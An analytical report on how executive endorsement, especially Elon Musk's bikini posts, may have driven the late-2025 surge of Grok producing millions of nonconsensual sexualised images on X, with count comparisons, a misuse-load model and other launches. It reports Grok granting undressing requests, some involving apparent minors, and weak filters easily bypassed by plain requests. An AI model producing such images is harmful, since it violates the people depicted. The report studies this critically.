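# Executive endorsement and the volume of misuse of newly launched AI features

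## What misuse load is and how an endorsement could change it

When an AI company launches a new feature, its chief executive often shows it off in public, and many people try it at once. Some of them try to do harm with it. The company has usually estimated before launch how much harm to expect, mostly by testing how the system responds to bad requests. Those tests don't measure how many bad requests will arrive, which may depend partly on what the executive posts. Whether it does, how strongly, and whether a company should plan for it before launch are open questions.

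Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on X, the social network that Musk also controls. In May 2025, *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that users could get Grok to undress women in photos. According to Newcombe, who covered the story for Gizmodo, Grok stopped short of full nudity and only dozens of people seemed to be asking. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported that Grok then began to decline such requests. In late December the edits returned on a much larger scale. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published in the New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the next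 nine, about fourteen times as many.

The timing suggests that Musk's post may have been a cause, but it also fits a new "edit image" button and a drop in Grok's refusals. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) dates the button to late December, and Fortune (2026) reported that the chatbot apparently started granting many more such requests in the same weeks. Telling these causes apart takes some definitions.

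### The arithmetic

Misuse load is the number of requests per day that try to use a feature for a harmful or forbidden purpose. It is a product of three terms:

A = N × r × m

N is the number of people with access, r is the average number of requests each of them makes per day, and m is the misuse share, the fraction of all requests that seek misuse. The system refuses some of those requests and fulfils the rest. If c is the compliance rate, meaning the fraction of misuse requests that the system fulfils, then the number of harmful outputs per day is

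H = A × c

As an invented example, suppose a million people have access to an image editor and make an average of one request every two days, or 500,000 requests a day. If 1% of those requests seek misuse, A is 5,000, and if the editor fulfils one misuse request in ten, H is 500. Now suppose the chief executive posts a risqué picture made with the editor. Half a million more people sign up, average use rises to two requests a day, and the misuse share rises from 1% to 4%. The misuse load is now 1,500,000 × 2 × 0.04 = 120,000, and if the editor still fulfils one misuse request in ten, H is 12,000.

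The safeguards are as good as before, but there is 24 times as much harm. None of the three changes is extreme on its own (factors of 1.5, 4 and 4), but they multiply. To get back to 500 harmful outputs a day, the company would have to cut its compliance rate from 10% to about 0.4%. If there had been no endorsement and the testers had underestimated c by a factor of two, H would have been only 1,000.

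N counts everyone who can use the feature, including people who never have. If a feature is already open to every account, publicity that prompts idle account holders to use it therefore raises r, and N grows only when new people join. r is also an average over people who differ widely in how much they misuse the feature. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. It confirmed 1,526 cases of sexualised imagery of real people, which came from 839 users. The 170 repeat requesters produced 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users produced a fifth. A surge in misuse could therefore come from many first-time requesters or from a few people making more requests, and the two would call for different remedies.

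The same study shows how hard m is to observe from outside. It found that about 3% of image conversations ended in a nonconsensual sexualised image (a sexualised picture of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent). This figure is not the misuse share, because the sample leaves out requests that Grok refused without producing an image. If Grok had refused half of the misuse requests and none of the others, m would have been nearly 6%.

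### What testing before launch measures

A pre-deployment risk estimate is a judgement, made before launch, of how much harm a feature is likely to cause. In practice it combines tests with expert opinion. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company imagines how someone could do harm with a model, tests the model against those scenarios, places it in a risk tier, and then decides whether the residual risk, the part that remains after safeguards, is acceptable given the scale and probability of harm. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards or does not deploy the model. The framework covers four kinds of severe harm, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not sexualised images. Some laws also require companies to assess risks, though X's three yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act never assessed Grok, as Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break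 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on how well such measures work in the real world as limited.

The tests mostly cover what happens once someone has decided to try to misuse a model. For weapons and cyberattacks, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming (experts deliberately attack the system), and uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. The paper describes systematic study of who the misusers would be as an underexplored opportunity.

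Testing of image generators usually produces an estimate of c. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a September 2026 image model, reports one. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through the complete system, and 1.09% of them got a forbidden image past every safeguard in one version of the model and 1.41% in the other. OpenAI adds that these numbers do not represent how often such prompts arise in real traffic. That frequency is most of what one would need to know to predict H. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports total use of more than 3 billion images a week, or roughly 430 million a day. At the 1.09% rate, about 4,700 forbidden images a day would get through if one request in a thousand sought one, and about 47,000 if one in a hundred did. The card provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

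A high compliance rate can also make the danger look greater than it is. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), models complied with about 90% of the test requests for help with one kind of cyberattack and gave accurate help in about half. The paper still rated the present danger as moderate, after considering who would use the help and what damage would follow. Some risk models do include volume. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, which together correspond to N × r × m.

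An endorsement could change the compliance rate c as well as N, r and m, because c depends on the mix of requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), rewording a harmful query while keeping its meaning changed the probability of a harmful answer, so a post that popularises a new phrasing could shift c. Higher volume also exposes rare failures. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), an evaluation can miss failures that later occur in use because a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. Both effects are small compared with a 24-fold change in load.

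### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout opens a feature to growing groups of users, with a check before each expansion. AI companies often do something similar before they open a system to everyone, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) applies the same reasoning to hospital AI, proposing that hospitals "learn before they scale" by starting with documentation or scheduling, where a mistake is less likely to hurt a patient, and moving to triage later. In the terms above, the company holds N down while it measures r, m and c on real users. But it measures them under the conditions of the trial, and if the chief executive posts about the feature between two stages, the next group may behave quite differently from the last.

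Many launches skip the stages. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* announced a rollout to all ChatGPT users that same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes how OpenAI gave everyone a basic mode of the previous version and kept a stronger one for paying subscribers. Charging for the stronger mode limits its N, but doesn't require the company to look at misuse before it admits more people. "Staged release" has another meaning in debates about open models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests a staged release in this sense, in which a developer publishes research papers first, then offers access through an interface, then releases the model's weights. Those stages are degrees of openness, but the size of the audience matters more directly for misuse load.

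### Kinds of endorsement

Executive endorsement means any public act by a company's leader that promotes, demonstrates, jokes about or excuses a use of its product. The mildest form is a plain announcement. Windows Central's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT images 4x faster and easier on the eyes* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling a new version of ChatGPT's image tool "something fun". A demonstration gives people more information. If an executive posts a cartoon of her own dog made with the tool, people learn that it draws cartoons and, if the request is visible, what to type.

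An executive may also demonstrate a feature with a riskier, borderline example. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* reported that Musk publicly asked Grok to put him in a bikini. He wronged nobody because the picture was of him, but the same request under a stranger's photo produces a nonconsensual sexualised image.

Jokes about abuse work differently, since the audience generally knows what the tool can do by the time a leader jokes. The Nightly's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* reports that Musk replied with laugh-cry emojis to bikini pictures of famous people when the Grok edits were already a scandal. A user could learn the owner's attitude from those replies.

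A leader can also promise fewer limits, sometimes long before a feature exists. Fortune noted that Musk has pitched Grok as edgier than its more guarded rivals. The Spokesman-Review reported that OpenAI had repeatedly teased an "adult mode" that had still not appeared as of January 2026. OpenAI's mode was meant for users who had verified their age, whereas a general reputation for edginess leaves users to guess where the limits are.

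Silence after complaints is hard to classify because it is not an act, and it counts as endorsement only if users take it as an excuse. Landymore wrote in Futurism that xAI at first said nothing about the sexualised images, and Gizmodo observed that Musk meanwhile kept posting Grok pictures, including one of a toaster in a bikini. Silence has no clear starting date, which makes a before-and-after comparison difficult, and in this case it overlapped with Musk's joking posts.

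People outside the company can do most of this too. Sophie Rain, an OnlyFans creator, drew 30 million impressions on 2 January with posts that invited Grok to edit her own pictures, according to esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all*. Posts like hers are a useful comparison for an executive's because she could publicise the feature and show how to use it but could not decide whom X would suspend.

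### Four routes from a post to a request

An endorsement might raise misuse load by making more people aware that the feature exists. Most of them will want it for something harmless, so the misuse share should stay level or even fall, but misuse load still rises because there are more requests in total. An advertisement seen by as many people should have much the same effect.

An endorsement might also increase misuse by showing people what to ask for. If so, new misuse should closely resemble the example in wording and subject. The executive's approval would not matter in this case, because a news report condemning the request would teach it just as well if it printed the wording.

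An endorsement can increase misuse by implying permission, and this is the route where the speaker's position matters. People infer from a leader's conduct that an act is acceptable, or at least that nobody will punish it. If so, misuse should rise even among people who already knew the feature and the wording to use, and it should spread to worse things than the leader showed. The same picture from a celebrity should have less effect. A credible condemnation or a wave of account suspensions should undo some of the effect, though neither can make people forget a technique.

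Reach means that the platform shows the leader's post to more people, which amplifies whatever the post conveys. If reach is at work, the effect grows with the number of views. On X, users' requests extend this reach beyond the leader's post. Fontana and colleagues describe how Grok makes and publishes an image in a single step, so every fulfilled request also shows the feature, the wording and the apparent lack of consequences to whoever scrolls past.

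| Route | N, people with access | r, requests per person per day | m, misuse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Rises if outsiders join | Rises as idle account holders try the feature | Level or lower |
| Instruction | Little change | Small rise | Rises, mostly in requests that copy the example |
| Permission | Little change | Small rise | Rises, including among existing users and in forms the leader never showed |
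| Reach | Rises with views | Rises with views | Depends on what the post conveys |

Sorting real events this way requires more than a count of images. Account creation dates help measure N, activity per account helps measure r, and the text of requests helps show whether people were copying an example. Separating a change in m from a change in c requires a record of refusals. X holds all of these data, while outsiders mostly see what Grok published. Conger and colleagues found a fourteenfold rise in all images, including harmless ones. That rise reflects N × r plus whatever Grok had stopped refusing, and it cannot show whether the misuse share changed unless somebody classifies images from both before and after 31 December.

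## The Grok image-editing surge and what can be attributed to Musk's posts

Grok had been able to edit photographs of strangers for about eight months when Musk posted his bikini picture. Estimating how much of the surge his post caused requires knowing what else happened in the last week of December and how fast the requests were already growing.

### The sequence to 8 January 2026

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an inquiry under Canada's privacy law, xAI let Grok's public account on X, @Grok, generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. Press reports of requests to undress people followed in May. In July xAI introduced a stronger model, Grok Imagine, which keeps a real person's face more recognisable after an edit. In August it added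 a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's own website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit. The brief also reports that requests to undress people escalated throughout December.

The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for the start of the winter trend. The earliest recent request it found that Grok had fulfilled was from 17 December. Requests increased on 27 December, when one user was making them under many people's posts, and by 30 December there were hundreds. Such a search misses anything users or X have since deleted, so the real numbers were probably higher.

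The "edit image" button arrived in the middle of this, on 23–24 December according to the Privacy Commissioner, who had written submissions from both companies. Creative Bloq's *Controversial new AI image editor has artists deserting X again* reproduces users' complaints about the button from 24 December, which fits the Commissioner's date, so the button was about a week old when Musk posted his bikini picture. Other reports suggest later dates. Musk advertised the button on 25 December with a video in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple, and PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) treats that post as the announcement. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported the button as new to the web version of X on 26 December.

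On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they began investigating that day, and X said that it had started its crisis protocol. So X was already treating the requests as an emergency when Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger and colleagues reported that he also shared a picture of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it.

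Musk's posts with the laughing emojis and the toaster in a bikini followed. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, also quotes January posts in which he boasted about Grok's place in the app rankings and blamed "heavy usage growth" for slow responses. On 3 January he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Grok was creating nearly 600,000 images a day at the peak, according to *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a reprint of a report by Conger, Freedman and Thompson. On 8 January X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users, and the main counts end on that date.

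### Making and publishing an image in one act

Fontana and colleagues list four steps that someone had to take before Grok to circulate a nonconsensual sexualised image: find a tool, upload a photograph of the victim, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere. Each step took some effort, and the gap before the last one gave people time to reconsider. On X, the photograph is usually already in the post to which the user replies, and Grok's answer is itself a public post.

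For *Grok Unleashed*, the AI Forensics data report behind the policy brief, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the 50,000 posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original post's author. The typical request therefore appeared under somebody else's post, where that person and their followers could see it.

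One edit could also prompt another. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes a 23-year-old student who found on New Year's Day that a stranger had used Grok to put her in a bikini, and that a second stranger had then asked for something more revealing.

Public replies are also the only reason outsiders could count any pictures. According to the Privacy Commissioner, pictures made on Grok's website, in its app or in the private Grok tab on X stay private unless the user shares them. The counts below exclude these private pictures.

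### The counts and their methods

Conger and colleagues report 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on. These totals come from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to identify images containing women and the other to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which makes 1.8 million of the 4.4 million. The reporters call this estimate conservative.

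The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the images, or 65%, as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of people who were probably children. Scaling these figures up to a total of about 4.6 million images, the Center estimated that there were 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images of people who were probably children. The Center has been in conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on X and lost in the first court, but its count of all images is within about 5% of the newspaper's.

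Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, and had a Google model describe each one. People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people looked like women. A manual check of 100 images gave about the same percentages.

Other counts cover a day or less. Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, followed the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, according to The Star. The other leading sites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour. Peryton Intelligence counted 199,612 requests on 2 January. The lowest figure comes from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. Copyleaks estimated roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the part of the stream it observed, and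 called the estimate conservative, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

Converted to a common unit, the counts look like this:

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | All images posted by @Grok | More than 4.4 million | 490,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
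| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images | No total |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 Jan | Suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |
| Peryton Intelligence | 2 Jan | Requests, not images | 199,612 | 199,612 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the newspaper counted only women and the Center counted everybody. If women made up 81% of the Center's sexualised images, as they did of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's data, then about 53% of the Center's sample was sexualised images of women. That would halve the gap between the Center's 65% and the newspaper's 41%. The same adjustment lowers Bouchaud's figure from 53% to about 43%, close to the newspaper's. The rest of the gap between the Center and the newspaper may come from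 the Center's wide definition, which includes any swimwear, and from the newspaper's caution.

Coverage explains more of the difference between the estimates. Oh's calculations also put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%. If that share holds for the day she measured, she saw about 190,000 images, well under half the newspaper's daily average. Either that was a slow day or her collection missed many posts, so her hourly rate is probably low even though her percentage is the highest. Peryton's number is also far below the newspaper's daily average, which suggests it covers only some kinds of request.

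None of the large counts measures harmful outputs exactly. A swimwear test doesn't show whether the person in the picture is real or agreed to it, so the three million include some pictures that harmed no one. The test also misses abuse that isn't sexual, such as the requests Indicator describes to show women in scenes that evoked physical assault.

### The sampling error on the images of children

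The Center's figure of 23,338 sexualised images of children looks exact, but it rests on 101 pictures. The share in the sample is p = 101 / 20,000, or 0.505%. For a random sample of size n, the standard error of a share is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.41% to 0.60%. Applied to the Center's total of 4.62 million images, that gives a range of about 18,800 to 27,900, or 19% either side of the estimate. The Center's much-quoted rate of one such image every 41 seconds could equally be one every 34 or one every 51. For sexualised images of all kinds the error is tiny, about 30,000 either way on three million, because the sample contained so many of them.

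This covers only sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be false positives, unless somebody checked them by hand. If it missed real cases, the count would be too low. Bouchaud's results give some idea of how much the method matters. Google's model classified 2% of his images as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. He looked through those by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his sample. At that rate the total would be closer to 7,000 than 23,000. Sampling error can't explain a gap that wide, but the two studies cover different days and use different criteria, and the share may also have grown in January.

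### What the totals can establish

In The Decoder's simplified account, the surge began after Musk shared his picture, and users quickly worked out that they could sexualise photographs of real people. The Quint's search shows that some users had worked this out by 17 December. It is harder to tell whether the number of edited images would have risen as high without Musk.

The totals do set a minimum for the rise in sexualised images. Even if every image from the nine days before 31 December had been a sexualised image of a woman, the 1.8 million from the next nine days would be 5.8 times as many. If such images made up 41% of the earlier total, as they did of the later one, their number rose fourteenfold, and if they made up 10%, it rose nearly sixtyfold.

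Demand for other images rose too. The Center's figures imply that about 1.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January were not sexualised. Excluding everything Grok posted before 31 December still leaves at least 1.3 million, more than four times the total for the previous nine days. Even if 85% of images were sexualised, Oh's figure, about 660,000 were not, roughly twice that total. Grok had little reason to refuse most of these requests before, so looser filters can't explain the increase. People must have been making many more requests, which is a rise in N × r as defined in the previous section.

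It is much less clear whether the misuse share m also rose. Bouchaud's 53% is a doubtful baseline because his sample, which runs from Christmas Day through 1 January, may consist mostly of images posted after Musk's picture. At the earlier average of 35,000 images a day, Grok would have posted about 208,000 in the six days to 30 December. If it posted 200,000 on each of the next two days, which is well below the average for that period, then two thirds of the images in Bouchaud's window came after Musk's picture. The Center's higher figure of 65% doesn't show a rise either, because it counts "sexualised" images, a broader category than Bouchaud's "minimal attire". The near match between his 43% for women and the newspaper's 41% is weak evidence that the share was steady around the turn of the year, and almost no evidence about the week before.

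None of these counts tracks the account's posts hour by hour through 31 December, but the newspaper plotted its totals by day and reported a peak of nearly 600,000 images. At 600,000 a day, Grok would have posted 5.4 million images in nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million, so it must have been near its peak for most of the period and must have reached that level within three or four days.

The existing trend could have produced the whole surge without Musk, provided that it was already well above its average by 30 December and doubling daily. If Grok posted 35,000 images that day, the average for the previous nine days, and the number then doubled every day until it reached 600,000 and stayed there, the total for the following nine days would be about 4.05 million, which is too low. Starting from 60,000 instead gives 4.44 million, which fits.

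Daily volume may already have been above its average when Musk posted. The Center's total covers 29 December to 8 January, and the newspaper's count of "more than 4.4 million" starts two days later. The difference implies 120,000 to 220,000 images on 29 and 30 December together, or 60,000 to 110,000 a day, against 13,000 to 27,000 a day in the week before that. If so, daily volume had grown two- to ninefold before Musk posted any bikini images. The inference is fragile, because a 5% disagreement between the two totals would be enough to invalidate it. But it is consistent with the Quint's search and with X's decision to start its crisis protocol on 28 December, and it makes the factor of fourteen more likely to be an upper limit on the effect of his posts than an estimate of it.

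One comparison suggests that Musk's posts had an effect. He also promoted image editing on 25 December, with a family photo, but Grok averaged only about 35,000 images a day over the period that includes that post. He promoted much the same capability to the same followers again within a week, and the surge came after that second post. If his posts mattered at all, what they showed probably mattered more than how many people they reached. However, this evidence comes from only two posts, and the trend had been under way for longer by the time of the second.

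### Rival causes

News reports often blamed the new button. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) attributes the wave to the recent rollout of an editing feature. Users had already been able to ask @Grok for edits since the spring, and Roboin notes that X's mobile app had offered editing since at least April, in a menu that was easy to miss. According to the Privacy Commissioner, the button led to Grok's website, and images made there appeared on X only if users posted them themselves. Counts of what @Grok posted therefore largely exclude the button's output. Millions of people could still have learned from the button that Grok edits photographs, and some of them would then have tagged the account, an awareness effect with a delay of about a week. The Commissioner connects the button with the heightened harm on X, and the companies say that misuse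 grew as the feature became more widely used.

For the reasons given above, the most serious rival explanation is the trend already under way, which could also grow without Musk's posts. More than half of the requests in a sample collected by the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* used similar or repeated language, some of it apparently copied and pasted. Because every request was public, people could have learned the wording from each other as easily as from Musk. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) says that the bikini trend began with famous figures and gives Musk as the example. He was among the public figures who appeared most often in Bouchaud's sample, as one would expect if some users were joining in his joke. But public figures of every kind made up only 6% of the images, so if people did take the idea from Musk, most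 of them applied it to someone much less famous.

Some of the sexualised pictures were self-promotion. Sophie Rain invited edits of her photographs on 2 January, which was too late to have started the climb but may have helped to sustain it. Counts of sexualised pictures also overstate misuse because they include pictures that their subjects asked for. Not all creators were willing, however. The Star quotes a costume performer who sells erotica and whose pictures users continued to edit after she had publicly told Grok that she did not consent.

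Money may also have contributed. X pays subscribers for engagement, and The Quint suggests that this encouraged people to post shocking edits. AI Forensics found that verified users generated 22% of the images before the January limits. If only verified users receive payouts, this motive could directly explain at most about a fifth of the images, plus any that those images inspired others to make.

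The extra free time people had over the holidays can't explain much of the difference between the "before" and "after" periods, because the first includes Christmas and the second includes New Year. Oh's count also began on Monday 5 January, when many people were back at work. Creative Bloq wondered whether X had timed the button's launch to get a few quiet days before lawyers returned from the holidays.

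Press coverage came slightly late. PetaPixel's article on the undressing trend appeared on 2 January, when the climb must already have been well advanced. Coverage probably helped keep the numbers high. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok rose to the top of app rankings in several regions as the controversy drew attention to it, and that average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. That increase is large for an app but small compared with the fourteenfold rise in images, and people could tag @Grok without the app. Most of the increase in images presumably came from people who already had X accounts. Publicity alone had also not been enough the previous June, when a post about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views, half a year before the surge.

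The remaining possible explanation is that xAI loosened Grok's filters. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately circumvented the safeguards, but AI Forensics reports that plain requests were enough. A former worker on Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If the compliance rate was still 90% in mid-December, looser filters could have raised harmful outputs by only a ninth. If xAI had cut the rate to 10% by then, a rise to full compliance would have multiplied them by ten. Fortune reported that Grok began granting more of these requests in late December, which suggests some loosening, but nobody outside the company has published a refusal rate for those weeks. Whatever set off the surge, it required weak filters,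 because a joke from Musk would have produced few sexualised pictures if Grok had declined to make them.

### Decisions inside xAI, and X's position

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously. Two said that after Musk left his government role in May 2025, he promoted in meeting after meeting a new measure of success called "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with Grok. The reporters describe a company that embraced sexual material as part of this push. At first xAI had told several teams to skip such material when they reviewed data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer it had changed the rule, and the worker on the image generator recalled being told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine.

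Two people said that safety staff at X had repeatedly told their superiors, in meetings and in messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The same staff struggled to find out which team at xAI to take their concerns to. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members, while rivals had dozens. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, weeks before the button appeared. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so much of this account rests on a few former insiders. The reporters also obtained documents, including a waiver that asked staff to accept work with sexual content.

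If the account is right, the effect of Musk's posts is harder to isolate. A leader who wants more use of a product and dislikes limits on it is likely both to post provocative examples and to allow loose filters. Because the two tend to occur together, some of what looks like the effect of the posts will be the effect of the filters. The warnings also show that people inside X foresaw this kind of misuse, though nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone forecast its volume.

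X places the responsibility on users. On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they had never intended Grok to produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They also said that X had suspended repeat and egregious offenders and reported some to the police. The Commissioner rejected the argument about responsibility under privacy law. The argument also doesn't settle whether Musk's posts contributed to the surge, because a user can be fully to blame for a request that he would not have made without seeing someone else's.

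Under the permission route, a credible threat should reduce misuse. Two days after Musk's warning, Oh was still counting thousands of sexualised images an hour, but the threat may not have been credible. The student in The Star's report complained to X about another post by one of the users who had altered her picture, and X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

### Records that would settle the question

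An analyst with X's own logs could settle most of this, because the logs should show requests, refusals, and which accounts saw Musk's posts and when. The analyst could compare people who saw the bikini picture on the morning of 31 December with equally active people who saw it that night or not at all. Requests should have risen first among the early viewers if the post was driving the surge, and in both groups together if the existing trend was. X's ranking system shows posts to the users most likely to enjoy them, so the analyst would also have to check that the two groups had been making similar requests in the days before.

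By contrast, a change to the filters would make refusals fall for all users at once, including those who had never seen a post by Musk, and xAI's record of software changes would show the date. Clicks on the "edit image" button would show how many people used it before they first tagged @Grok. Classifying the requests made from 22 December to 8 January would show what share were misuse.

Outsiders could begin to estimate the share without X's help. Bouchaud and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both hold samples that span 31 December. If they kept the date of each image, either could split its sample at that date and compare the two parts using a single definition. If the difference between the two totals is real, the Center's sample should contain between 500 and 1,000 images from 29 and 30 December, enough to estimate the earlier share to within about five percentage points.

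## Other launches compared, with and without a leader's example

On X, weak filters, public replies and Musk's bikini picture coincided in the winter of 2025–26, so their effects are hard to separate. Other launches had only some of these factors. Sam Altman of OpenAI promoted two products with images of himself, but both had stronger filters than Grok. Google's image editor drew hundreds of millions of requests although no single executive set the example. The undressing app DeepNude got its surge of users in 2019 from press reports that condemned it.

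### ChatGPT images, March 2025

OpenAI released a new image generator inside ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. The same day, Grant Slatton, an engineer in Seattle, posted a picture of his family and dog on a beach, redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Kumar (2025), in *Who is Grant Slatton?*, credits the post, which nearly 49 million people viewed, with popularising the trend. On 26 March, Altman changed his profile picture on X to a Ghibli-style portrait of himself, and Gizmodo described him as endorsing a trend that already existed. He could not have started the trend, but he may have made it bigger.

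At first only paying subscribers could use the tool. Altman wrote that it was "wayyyy more popular than we expected", according to Soap Central. Within days he complained that OpenAI's chips were "melting", and the company limited use and delayed the launch for free accounts (TechRadar, *‘Our GPUs are melting’*). On Monday 31 March ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, according to Fortune (2025), which also quotes Altman asking people to "please chill on generating images".

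The download figures suggest that access mattered more than Altman's portrait for bringing in new people. In the week of the portrait, downloads of the ChatGPT app rose 11% and weekly users 5%, according to Sensor Tower data in Reuters' *Ghibli effect* (2025). Free users got the tool the following week, when downloads rose 216% and weekly users 27% (Pandey, *MMM*, 2025). The trend was still spreading by itself, so free access may not explain the whole difference. But Altman's portrait seems unlikely to be the main cause of a jump that came a week later.

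Most of the people who made images already used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that over 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week, or about 100 million a day. Pandey reports that the app passed 200 million weekly users in the week of the launch. Weekly users grew by 5% and then 27% from about 190 million, which adds about 64 million people over the two weeks, fewer than half the number who made images. This estimate is rough because Sensor Tower counts only the app. The surge was more a rise in r, requests per person, than in N, the number of people with access.

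OpenAI published no count of misuse, and it isn't obvious what one should have included. On launch day the company said the tool would refuse to imitate a living artist, but *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reported that it allowed "broader studio styles". Hayao Miyazaki, the Ghibli co-founder whose films made the style famous, was alive at the time, aged 84. Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing other makers of image generators, called the trend exploitation.

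If Ortiz is right, Altman's portrait demonstrated a harmful use, and the misuse share must have risen sharply. Under OpenAI's position, he endorsed a harmless use and the share probably fell. OpenAI, whose chief executive posted the portrait, also decided which of these descriptions its records would reflect.

Altman had also given a kind of permission in words. Around the launch he wrote that the tool should make offensive images "within reason" for users who want them, according to Soap Central. Coverage over the following days was mostly about copyright and overloaded servers, not offensive pictures. This is weak evidence that users behaved well, because an image made in ChatGPT stays private until somebody posts it. *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI*, a 2025 paper, gives an idea of how little outsiders could see. It counts 24.3 million posts with Ghibli-related hashtags on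 six platforms between May 2024 and May 2025. Even if each had carried one picture from the tool's first week, they would have made up only 3.5% of that week's images.

### Sora 2, autumn 2025

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI announced Sora 2, a video generator, and an app for sharing the results. An AI-generated Altman presented it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Officially Launches Video Generator Sora 2, Now With Social Feed*. Users could record their own faces and choose who could put them in videos, and Altman let everyone use his. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora app floods feeds with AI Sam Altman deepfakes*, describes how fake Altmans filled the feed within hours, serving at McDonald's, stealing computer chips and chatting with Pokémon.

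This was about as strong an endorsement as an executive can give, and people clearly acted on it. The videos didn't misuse Altman's likeness, though, because he had agreed to them. Under the app's rules, users who wanted to do the same with someone else's likeness needed that person's permission.

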